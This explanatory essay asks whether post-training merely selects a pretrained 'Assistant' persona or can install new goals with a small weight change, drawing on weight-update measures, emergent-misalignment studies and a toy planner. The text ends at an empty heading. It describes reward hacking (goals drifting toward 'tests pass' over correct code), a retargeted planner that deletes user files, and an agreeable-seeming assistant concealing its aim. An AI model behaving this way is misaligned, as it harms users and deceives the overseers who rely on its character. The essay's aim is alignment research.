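# How much post-training changes a language model's weights, and what that says about its character and goals

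## What post-training is and how a weight change is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text by training on a very large body of books, web pages and code, and the result is a base model. Post-training is all the later training, on demonstrations, preferences and rewards, that turns a base model into a chat assistant or a solver of hard problems.

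Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a DeepSeek base model by reinforcement learning (RL), with rewards for correct final answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. Yet RL seems to barely move the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares released checkpoints of several open models and reports that RL from a base model shifted the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size, while a long stretch of pretraining shifted them by more than a third. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports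 that RL leaves 70–95% of individual weights effectively unchanged.

A small weight change from post-training can be interpreted in two ways. On the selection view, the change should be small, because pretraining has already taught the network to write as many different characters, and post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On the installation view, a small change in the right place can still create new goal-pursuing machinery that doesn't belong to any character from the pretraining text. Someone who understands the assistant's character can predict most of what the system will do if the selection view is right, but on the installation view, the system's behavior in some unusual situation might depend on something else, even if the character is perfectly agreeable. The disagreement depends heavily on what "small" means, and researchers use the word for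 several different quantities.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the signal is the next token in the text, and training raises the probability that the network gives that token. A base model therefore continues whatever text it receives, such as a recipe or an argument on a web forum. If it receives the opening of a dialogue with an assistant, it will usually continue that too.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now example responses that a person or another model has written for given prompts.

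Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. In its older form, developers use people's comparisons to train a separate reward model, a network that gives any response a score. An RL algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then uses the score as its signal and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. Its signal is the pair of responses, and training widens the gap in probability between the preferred one and the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as a form of RL, so a claim about what "RL" does to the weights may cover DPO too.

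Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts an automatic check in the place of the judge. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, uses the wider label "rule-based rewards", since the rules may cover an answer's format as well as its correctness. The model writes its own answers, a program compares each final answer with the known one (or runs the code), and that verdict is the signal: one number for the whole answer, however many thousand tokens it took. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of answers and gives answer i the advantage

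A_i = (R_i − μ) / (s + ε),

where R_i is the answer's reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The tokens of an answer with a positive advantage become likelier, those of an answer with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single step can gain by shifting the probabilities. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

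Real pipelines can skip or repeat these stages. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues began with SFT on thousands of conversational examples, then ran RL, then SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finally RL again. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, notes that the first RL round used only rule-based rewards, while the second added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Post-training is therefore a sequence of stages, and there is no reason to expect each one to change the weights by the same amount.

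### Norm, sparsity and rank

Most of a model's weights sit in rectangular matrices. A layer receives a vector x, a list of some thousands of numbers that represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a matrix W. If W₀ is the matrix before a training stage and W₁ the matrix after it, the weight update is

ΔW = W₁ − W₀,

and the layer now computes W₁x = W₀x + ΔWx. For a given input the old product is still there; the update adds a term to it.

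The simplest measure of that term is its relative norm, ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖, where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Shiromani computes it over all the weights of a model at once, which gives the "thousandth". That figure holds for the runs of RL from a base model (0.0006 to 0.0015) and roughly for DPO (0.0001 to 0.001), but the SFT stages moved the weights by about 0.15. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) applied a similar ratio to two Qwen models and got about 0.0014 after RL in both, against 0.0035 and 0.0094 after SFT. RL moved the weights less than SFT in both works, but the size of an SFT update varies widely between training runs, so the claim that post-training barely changes the weights should be limited to RL and preference training.

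Update sparsity is the share of individual weights that stay where they were. With n weights in all, Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / n,

and they treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Any such count depends on the tolerance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the weights around it, and by that standard not one weight changed in either of the guide's two training runs.

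Rank takes a little more explaining. One can split any matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each v is an input pattern, each u an output pattern, and the numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values, are strengths. A piece works like this: take the amount of pattern v in the input, multiply it by σ, and add that much of pattern u to the output. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe such a piece as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern, with the singular value as the strength of the route. The rank of ΔW is the number of routes whose strength is not zero.

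Since rank gives a barely perceptible route the same weight as a dominant one, researchers often prefer the stable rank,

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

If all the routes are equally strong, this equals the rank. If one route dwarfs the rest, it is close to one.

These measures are independent of one another. Four hypothetical updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, are enough to show this.

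| Update | Entries left unchanged | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small multiple of the identity matrix | 99.98% | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| The outer product of two dense vectors | none | 1 | 1 |
| Random Gaussian noise | none | 4,096 | about 1,024 |
| One route of strength 10 and 4,095 of strength 0.1, in random directions | none | 4,096 | 1.4 |

The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding a multiple of it changes only 4,096 of 16.8 million entries. This is about as sparse as a full-rank update can be. The outer product abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is a_i times b_j, changes every entry but has rank one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) gives the formula behind the figure for noise. A random matrix with m rows and n columns has a stable rank close to mn / (√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum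 when the matrix is square. A reported stable rank should therefore be compared with this baseline as well as with the maximum.

The norm is independent of all this, because one can scale any of the four updates up or down. Scaling can also change a sparsity count if the count ignores changes below a set tolerance. Suppose the identity update has 0.0001 in each diagonal entry, and an outer product has the same norm spread evenly over all its entries. Each entry of the outer product is then about 0.0000016. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a researcher would count 4,096 changed weights in the identity update and none in the outer product, although the outer product changed all 16.8 million.

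The measures are also independent outside toy cases. *GeoRA* (2026), a paper on low-rank training for RLVR, finds that the singular values of sparse and dense random noise are nearly indistinguishable, so sparsity does not by itself make an update low-rank. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in two ways: with GRPO, and with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to all the weights, scores each noisy copy, and moves the model towards the copies that did well. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO and to 75.1% with evolution strategies, but the weight changes were very different. The GRPO update had a norm of 1.0, left 88% of entries unchanged (at the same tolerance as before) and had an average stable rank of 60. The evolution strategies update had a norm of 87, left 3.8% unchanged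 and had an average stable rank of 1,100. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of the larger change to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task.

A change of a thousandth of the norm is small, but its direction can matter far more than its length. For a small step along each update, Shiromani calculated how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Shiromani then divided the result by the figure for a random step of the same length. The ratio was about 5 for SFT, roughly 400 to 1,500 for RL with verifiable rewards, 400 to 23,000 for DPO, and about 1 for the late windows of pretraining.

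### Low-rank adapters

The outer product in the table is also the simplest case of a widely used training method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix and trained two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number that the user picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r. B starts at zero, so training begins at the original model. After training, BA can be added into W, and the model then runs with no extra computation. The pair of matrices is called a low-rank adapter, and the method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

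For a d by k matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank r has r(d + k) trainable parameters instead of dk. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank one, that is 8,192 instead of 16.8 million. On OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters as much as 10,000-fold. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 overview by Li, Zhang and Giannakis, says LoRA has since become the standard method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. In the experiments reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, even rank-one adapters matched full training for RL on mathematics problems. Although a rank-one adapter for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 8,192 trainable parameters, it will generally change every entry of the matrix.

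The idea has an older root. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues asked how few adjustable numbers a network needs in order to learn a task. In place of all the weights θ they trained a short vector z and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix that spreads the few numbers in z over all the weights. The shortest z with which training still reaches a chosen share of full performance, commonly 90%, gives the task's intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues carried the method over to pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). RoBERTa-Large, a text model with 355 million parameters, needed only about 200 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of the full result on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and about 800 on a similar test with pairs of questions.

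Based on this result, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that weight updates also have a low "intrinsic rank". The hypothesis proved useful, but it does not follow from the earlier result, because an update Pz with 200 free numbers changes practically every weight, and the resulting matrices generally have full rank. The tasks were also yes-or-no judgements about pairs of sentences, which are far from a new ability, let alone a new aim.

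### Characters and goals

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can simulate in text. The term is central to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic that sets out the selection view. It gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a base model has to represent what David wants and what he would do to get it. Pretraining text contains many such characters, including real and invented people, machines from science fiction, and earlier chatbots.

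Goal-directed computation is internal processing that represents preferred outcomes, weighs the consequences of actions and picks actions to bring those outcomes about. Marks and colleagues describe agency in nearly these words, but concede that it has no well-established definition. A coding assistant does this in a modest way when it searches a program for the information it needs to finish a request. Both sides of the dispute can accept that trained models do this sort of thing, because David has goals and a network that simulates him must do some of his planning. They disagree about whether all the goal-directed computation in a post-trained model belongs to a persona.

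RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Marks and colleagues point to networks that started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. One reason to expect a different result in a language model is that it has so little left to learn during RL. Marks and colleagues argue that the less a model learns during RL, and the more of its computation it inherits from the base model, the more completely the persona should account for its behaviour. If the weight change ΔW is small, it may therefore seem that the model has learned hardly anything, and that any goals it has were already a character's goals.

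A small change in the weights does not necessarily mean that the model learned little. Norm, sparsity and rank are properties of the matrix ΔW, and none of them determines what effect the new term ΔWx has after the rest of the network has acted on it. For example, an update that maps one input pattern to one output pattern could make the model's answers slightly more polite, or it could activate many existing mechanisms in situations where they were previously inactive. Both updates could have the same norm, sparsity and rank.

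## The view that post-training selects an existing character

A base model can act as a simple chat assistant without any change to its weights (ΔW = 0). Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 example in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request and let a pretrained model continue the text. The sample conversations made one kind of character likely, and the model wrote what such a character would write next. On the selection view, post-training does much the same thing, except that the effect no longer depends on the prompt.

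In the persona selection model, which is Marks and colleagues' version of this view, post-training refines a character called the Assistant. They argue that the refinements stay roughly within the space of personas that the language model already had. They don't claim that the idea is new. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of agents in 2022, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role-play in 2023, and the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in 2025 about how little substance the assistant character had at first.

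### Why reuse would be the easy solution

The argument starts from the claim that a network needs a general mechanism for working out what an agent with given goals and beliefs would do, because the characters it must predict in pretraining text have very different aims and circumstances. If the goals change, the same mechanism produces a different agent's behavior. Marks and colleagues call this a sort of "meta-agency".

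Post-training is narrow by comparison, since nearly all of it consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant. Developers reward answers that a helpful, knowledgeable person might give. A network that can already simulate such people can fit this data by consistently simulating one of them. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a task where simulating a character would help little, such as writing strange strings that decode into the movements of robotic arms.

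Training could still build a second, separate source of goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues think this unlikely, because deep learning probably favours reusing existing mechanisms. They compare it to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes in different vertebrates rather than growing a new set each time. This is an analogy, not a measurement, but the way gradient descent works gives a reason to take it seriously. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on the output, so it has very little to adjust in a mechanism that doesn't exist yet, compared with one that already affects the output.

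They also argue that post-training teaches the model little that is new. A base model has read both good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is often the likelier continuation. Training it to write good code may therefore draw out an ability it already had. Marks and colleagues admit that it is very poorly understood how far this holds. In support, they cite a finding that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. As evidence against it, they cite work by Donoway and colleagues, in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

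This argument does not depend on how much the weights change. The measurements of ΔW support the selection view only if one adds the premise that a model whose weights change very little has learned very little, which is doubtful because a small update can have large effects. Someone can reject that premise and still hold the selection view on the grounds that reusing what the model already has is easy.

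### Fine-tuning as conditioning

The strictest form of the view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense that word has in probability theory. Given a piece of text x, a base model implicitly spreads its bets over hypotheses h about who is writing. A training example that pairs x with the response y then works as evidence about the writer:

P(h | x, y) = P(y | x, h) P(h | x) / P(y | x).

Training on a response raises the probability of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers that of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model assigns a 90% probability that the person answering a medical question is competent, 8% that they are careless and 2% that they are malicious, and that these three kinds of people would give a certain harmful answer 0.1%, 5% and 30% of the time. After training on that answer, the probabilities become 8%, 37% and 55%. After a second answer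 that the three would give at the same rates, the probability of malice is about 90%. Real training moves a model far less with each example, but the direction would be the same. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

The account also explains why training on the same response can have different effects depending on the prompt. If the user asks for insecure code, an honest programmer and a saboteur would both supply it, so the response is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on such prompts do not become broadly misaligned. Plain statements can also be evidence about a character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told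 to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

One objection is that the account could also have explained a different result. Most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so if training on it had produced a sloppy but friendly assistant, defenders could have claimed that as a success too. They can reply that the code in the training data was blatantly unsafe, and that the account only requires the model to become more malicious than it was before training. Still, the prediction depends on the likelihoods P(y | x, h), which are guesses in most discussions. To predict the result instead of explaining it afterward, a researcher could estimate these likelihoods in advance by prompting the base model to write as each character and measuring the probability it gives to the training responses.

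Marks and colleagues think the strict form is too strong. In one of their experiments, a user promises to set a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a very harmful one if it lands tails, and the model has to complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. A model that only predicted text containing an Assistant should not predict that coins will land the way the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. If so, the selection view could still hold, but the model would no longer be a pure predictor. However, they find that post-trained models still write like base models in most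 text outside the dialogue format. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the request as if it were a line in the file of a programming notebook.

### The optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning

For one common kind of RL, the link with conditioning is a theorem. In RL from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to a whole response x, let π(x) be the probability after training, and let r(x) be the reward. Training then maximises

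J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π, and β sets the price of departing from π₀. The KL divergence is the sum over all x of π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)), so one can collect both terms into a single sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log[ π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ].

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), gives

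π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence.

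Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%, and the rarest earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. With β = 0.2, the optimum gives the rare answer a probability of 60%, and with β = 0.1, 99.6%. In both cases the two unrewarded answers keep their ratio of ten to one, because the optimum preserves the starting odds between any two answers with equal rewards. If the reward is simply pass or fail and β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches exactly the starting model's distribution conditioned on passing. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same passing answer scores as well as any other. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it can happen even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

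It is tempting to conclude that RL can only select among things the base model already does. But the formula holds for any reward whatever. Choose any distribution p(x) as a target, however odd, and set

r(x) = β log( p(x) / π₀(x) ).

Then π* is exactly p. With a suitable reward, the same formula can produce a patient tutor, a schemer unlike any known character, or a program that hides chess moves in recipes. It rules out only responses with zero probability under the starting model, and a language model normally gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability. The form of the optimum therefore cannot show that training selected a persona.

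A claim about personas needs more structure. *R²A* (2026), a paper on controlling the characters that models adopt, splits a model's behaviour into persona selection, the probability q(z) of being in persona state z, and persona realisation, the probability P(x | z) of writing x in that state. Leaving out the prompt, and writing a sum where the paper has an integral,

π(x) = Σ q(z) P(x | z).

Pure selection would change q and leave P alone. The KL-penalised optimum generally changes both, because the factor exp(r(x)/β) also reweights the responses that a single persona might give. For example, a base model might answer 20% of the time as a careful mathematician who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise as a guesser who is right 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 20%. Always choosing the mathematician would raise accuracy to 60%. Conditioning on correct answers raises it to 100%, with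 the mathematician writing 60% of the answers and the guesser 40%, so both are now always right. A defender can call this refinement, since Marks and colleagues claim that post-training refines personas as well as selecting among them. But a guesser who is always right is no longer the character that pretraining produced, and the formula does not limit how far refinement can go.

The theorem also describes the end point of an idealised process. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent π*. Developers often stop training early instead of relying on the penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result still holds when they do, though it treats such results as only suggestive of practice anyway. Most importantly, π* is a distribution over text, so two networks could produce it with different internal workings and very different weight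 updates.

### Evidence from inside the network

Finding out whether post-training reuses the base model's characters therefore requires looking at the model's internal workings, which also provide the best evidence for the selection view. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Traits and concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of such a direction to its activations while it writes, which tests whether the direction affects behaviour.

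Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Assistant Axis* to map the characters that three open models can play. They told each model to act as one of 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and pirates, and asked each character the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get a vector for that character. The main direction of variation among these vectors was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' default behaviour lay almost at the consultant end. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average over all the other characters.

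Two tests connect the axis to pretraining. In the first, the main directions of variation in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. But Lu and colleagues gave the base model answers that the post-trained model had written, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, not that it would write them unprompted. In the second test, they took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training later added other associations,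 such as being an AI.

A model can still play other characters after post-training. The three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompted to adopt a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions without one. Lu and colleagues say that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant, as one would expect if it had changed the default character and left the others in place. However, the directions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but a map of characters cannot establish that.

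Single traits show a similar pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which they named persona vectors. Both prompts and fine-tuning could move a model along these vectors, and Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning works like conditioning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from checkpoints early in pretraining and found that they still steered the fully post-trained model. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, and most of the suppression occurred during DPO. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier can detect emotional content from a base model's activations as well as from those of its instruction-tuned counterpart, although post-training rearranges their geometry.

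A sparse autoencoder is a finer tool. It is a separate network that learns to represent activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. The feature that most strongly controlled misbehaviour was one they called the "toxic persona", which responds most in pretraining text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with RL, where the only training signal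 is one number per answer. They suggest that a signal with so little information could have such a broad effect because it activated a representation the model already had.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features of this kind in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one such feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages produced mostly incoherent text and little misalignment, though it should have produced more if fine-tuning only had to activate an existing villain persona. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer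 pairs that another model had written from the same pages produced more misalignment, in up to 10% of answers. In one interpretation the researchers offer, which fits the selection view, fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role, so it needs examples in which the assistant is speaking. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

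Both of these experiments started from models that had already gone through post-training and then applied a short, narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might change the representations too much for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The step from base model to assistant needs its own comparison. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, though not perfectly. A crosscoder goes further by learning one dictionary for two models at once, with a separate output vector for each feature in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual way to sort the results:

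R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_post‖),

where d_base and d_post are a feature's output vectors in the two models. A value near one half means that the models share the feature, a value near one that it belongs to the base model, and a value near zero that it belongs to the post-trained model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applied crosscoders with 73,728 features to the middle layer of a small Gemma model, before and after chat training. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features were specific to the chat model. The new features in such comparisons often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the tokens that mark turns in a dialogue.

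Even if fewer than 1% of a layer's features are new, that can still be several hundred features, and counting them doesn't measure how much they matter. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features learned later, in which case researchers will keep finding the inherited ones. The method of Vetter and colleagues can also miss new features, because it measures which existing features became stronger or weaker and cannot detect one that the dictionary lacks. The evidence makes it hard to believe that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that post-training adds nothing new.

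### What the view predicts about weight updates

An idea from informal discussion among AI safety researchers in 2026 ties the selection view more closely to weights. It holds that RLVR changes how readily a model does the things it can do but leaves its underlying representations almost alone, while SFT can change the representations too. In the technical version, some patterns of change in a network's outputs are easier to produce than others. RLVR would alter how far the model moves along each pattern, and SFT would rotate the patterns themselves. The proponent offered this as a rough mental model, based on indirect evidence from weight matrices, and was unsure whether it holds over long training runs. It also fits poorly with the best evidence that models reuse personas, because much of that evidence comes from SFT, which is supposed to change representations more.

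The persona selection model implies no particular norm, sparsity or rank for ΔW. A small update is unsurprising if the desired character is familiar, since even a prompt can produce a rough version of it. But a large update would not refute the view. In Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategies run, much of the change in the weights hardly affected task performance, and change of that kind could leave every persona intact.

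If ΔW mostly selects a persona, the output patterns it adds should line up with directions that the base model already uses for characters and traits. Steering or prompting the base model, without updating its weights, should then reproduce most of the change in behaviour. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) similarly argues that a base model should already contain all the ingredients of the persona that post-training develops, so researchers should be able to learn a good deal about the finished assistant by questioning its base model. New abilities are a partial exception. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can probably teach some from scratch, and no character in the pretraining text knows the exact commands for a newly invented tool. They also expect the argument based on how little models learn in post-training to weaken as developers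 do more of it, although they had not noticed the persona model becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025.

Several kinds of results would count against the view. Researchers might find features that exist only in the post-trained model and carry out planning, rather than marking refusals or dialogue turns. They might remove the part of an update that acts through known persona directions and find that the model still pursues the same goal. Or a model might pursue one goal through every character it plays, including characters who would not share it, when no prompt or steering vector could bring out that goal in the base model. The coin-flip result is already slight evidence against the view, since the Assistant's preferences showed up in the user's words. Marks and colleagues can explain it as leakage, but if they allow any amount of leakage, no such result could count against them.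 For a fair test, they would need to state beforehand how far the Assistant's traits should spread.

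## The view that a small change can install new goal-directed computation

Defenders of the installation view can begin with the mathematical point that two networks with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. Networks can also behave alike despite having very different weights.

In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording tested how closely changes in a network's weights track changes in its outputs. They trained a small image classifier, saved a copy after each pass through the data, and measured how far the weights and the outputs on the same images had moved between copies. For most of training, the passes that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. Networks with different random starting weights were far apart in weight space, but their outputs were about the same at first and changed in almost the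 same way early in training. When measured from the start of training, the weight and output distances did rise together, although the ratio between them kept changing. A post-training update is also measured from a starting point, so within one run a larger ΔW probably does mean a larger change in behaviour, but the norm alone cannot show how large.

### A planner with a stored goal

A toy example makes the point sharper. Suppose a network contains a planner. For each available action a, the planner predicts the outcome as a list of features o(a). A later matrix W compares that list with a stored goal vector g:

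score(a) = g · o(a) = g₁o₁(a) + g₂o₂(a) + …

The network takes the action with the highest score. Suppose there are two features, the safety of the user's files and the time the user saves, and g = (2, 1).

| Action | Predicted outcome | Score with g | Score with −g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the files, then update the system | (3, 1) | 7 | −7 |
| Update the system at once | (1, 3) | 5 | −5 |
| Delete the files to make room | (−4, 2) | −6 | 6 |

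Say that W writes the score along an output direction u of length one, so that uᵀW = gᵀ. Now add the rank-one update

ΔW = −2ugᵀ.

The new score is g · o(a) − 2g · o(a) = −g · o(a), and the matrix's outputs in every direction perpendicular to u stay the same. The change of sign reverses the ranking of the actions, so a network that used to back up the files now deletes them. The planner is unchanged and still correctly predicts that deletion loses the files, but that prediction now gives deletion the highest score.

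This edit is very small. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a model with eight billion weights of similar typical size, the edit's norm is about 0.0014 times the whole model's norm, which is within the range Shiromani measured for RL from a base model. If u is a single output coordinate, the edit changes about one weight in two million.

The rank-one update u(h − g)ᵀ replaces g with any other goal vector h, so reversal is only one case. But h can only put value on features the planner already represents. If nothing in o(a) tracks how much computing power the agent controls, no edit to the goal vector can make the planner seek computing power.

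RL would also find such edits without anyone intending them. Suppose the network samples actions with probability proportional to exp(score). One plain policy-gradient step then changes the goal vector by

Δg = ηA(o(a) − ō),

where η is the step size, A is the advantage of the action taken, and ō is the average outcome over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The goal vector moves towards whatever set the rewarded action apart. If one feature stands for "the program is correct" and another for "the tests pass", and the reward depends on the tests, g gains weight on passing tests whenever the two come apart.

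The toy example assumes that the planner is separate from its goal and that the goal is stored in the weights. In a base model, a character's goal comes mostly from the context. The story describes David's ambitions, and the activations carry that information to the parts of the network that work out his next move. To store a goal in the weights, training would have to fix a value that the context used to supply. That seems possible, but the toy example cannot show that it happens.

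### Reweighting, retargeting and building

In an extended version of the example, the network holds several goal vectors, one for each character it can play, and a selector that chooses among them based on context. Post-training could then do any of the following.

- **Reweighting** changes the selector, so that one existing character turns up more often.
- **Retargeting** gives the existing planner a goal vector that belonged to none of the characters.
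- **Building** creates machinery for predicting outcomes and comparing actions where the network had none.

A small update can produce reweighting, since a prompt can do that with no update at all. By the arithmetic above, it could plausibly produce retargeting too. Building a planner from nothing would be harder, because a planner consists mostly of knowledge about what leads to what, and storing that knowledge takes many weights. Between these cases, a small update might connect abilities a language model already has, such as predicting consequences, comparing options and detecting errors, in a new way. In informal discussion of RLVR, one researcher suggested that training could connect a base model's existing error detectors to whatever makes it go back and try again. That would create a new procedure from existing components.

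Retargeting is hard to classify because it gives a new goal to a planner that comes from pretraining. A defender of the selection view might count it as selection, since the planner already existed and the base model would have played a character with the new goal if a prompt had described one. But that is probably true of almost any goal that fits in a sentence, and if every such goal counts as already there to select, the selection view predicts nothing. The view can make predictions because traits occur together. Text about conscientious people links their care over details to their honesty, so someone who has seen a few of the Assistant's traits can guess the others. Retargeting lets the reward set one goal while leaving the related traits unchanged. The result could be a courteous, candid-sounding assistant whose manner gives no hint of its aim, and anyone who relied on its character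 would mispredict its behavior. Retargeting of that kind should count as installation. A slight shift in what the Assistant cares about is better described as refinement, though there is no sharp line between the two.

### What a few weights can and cannot do

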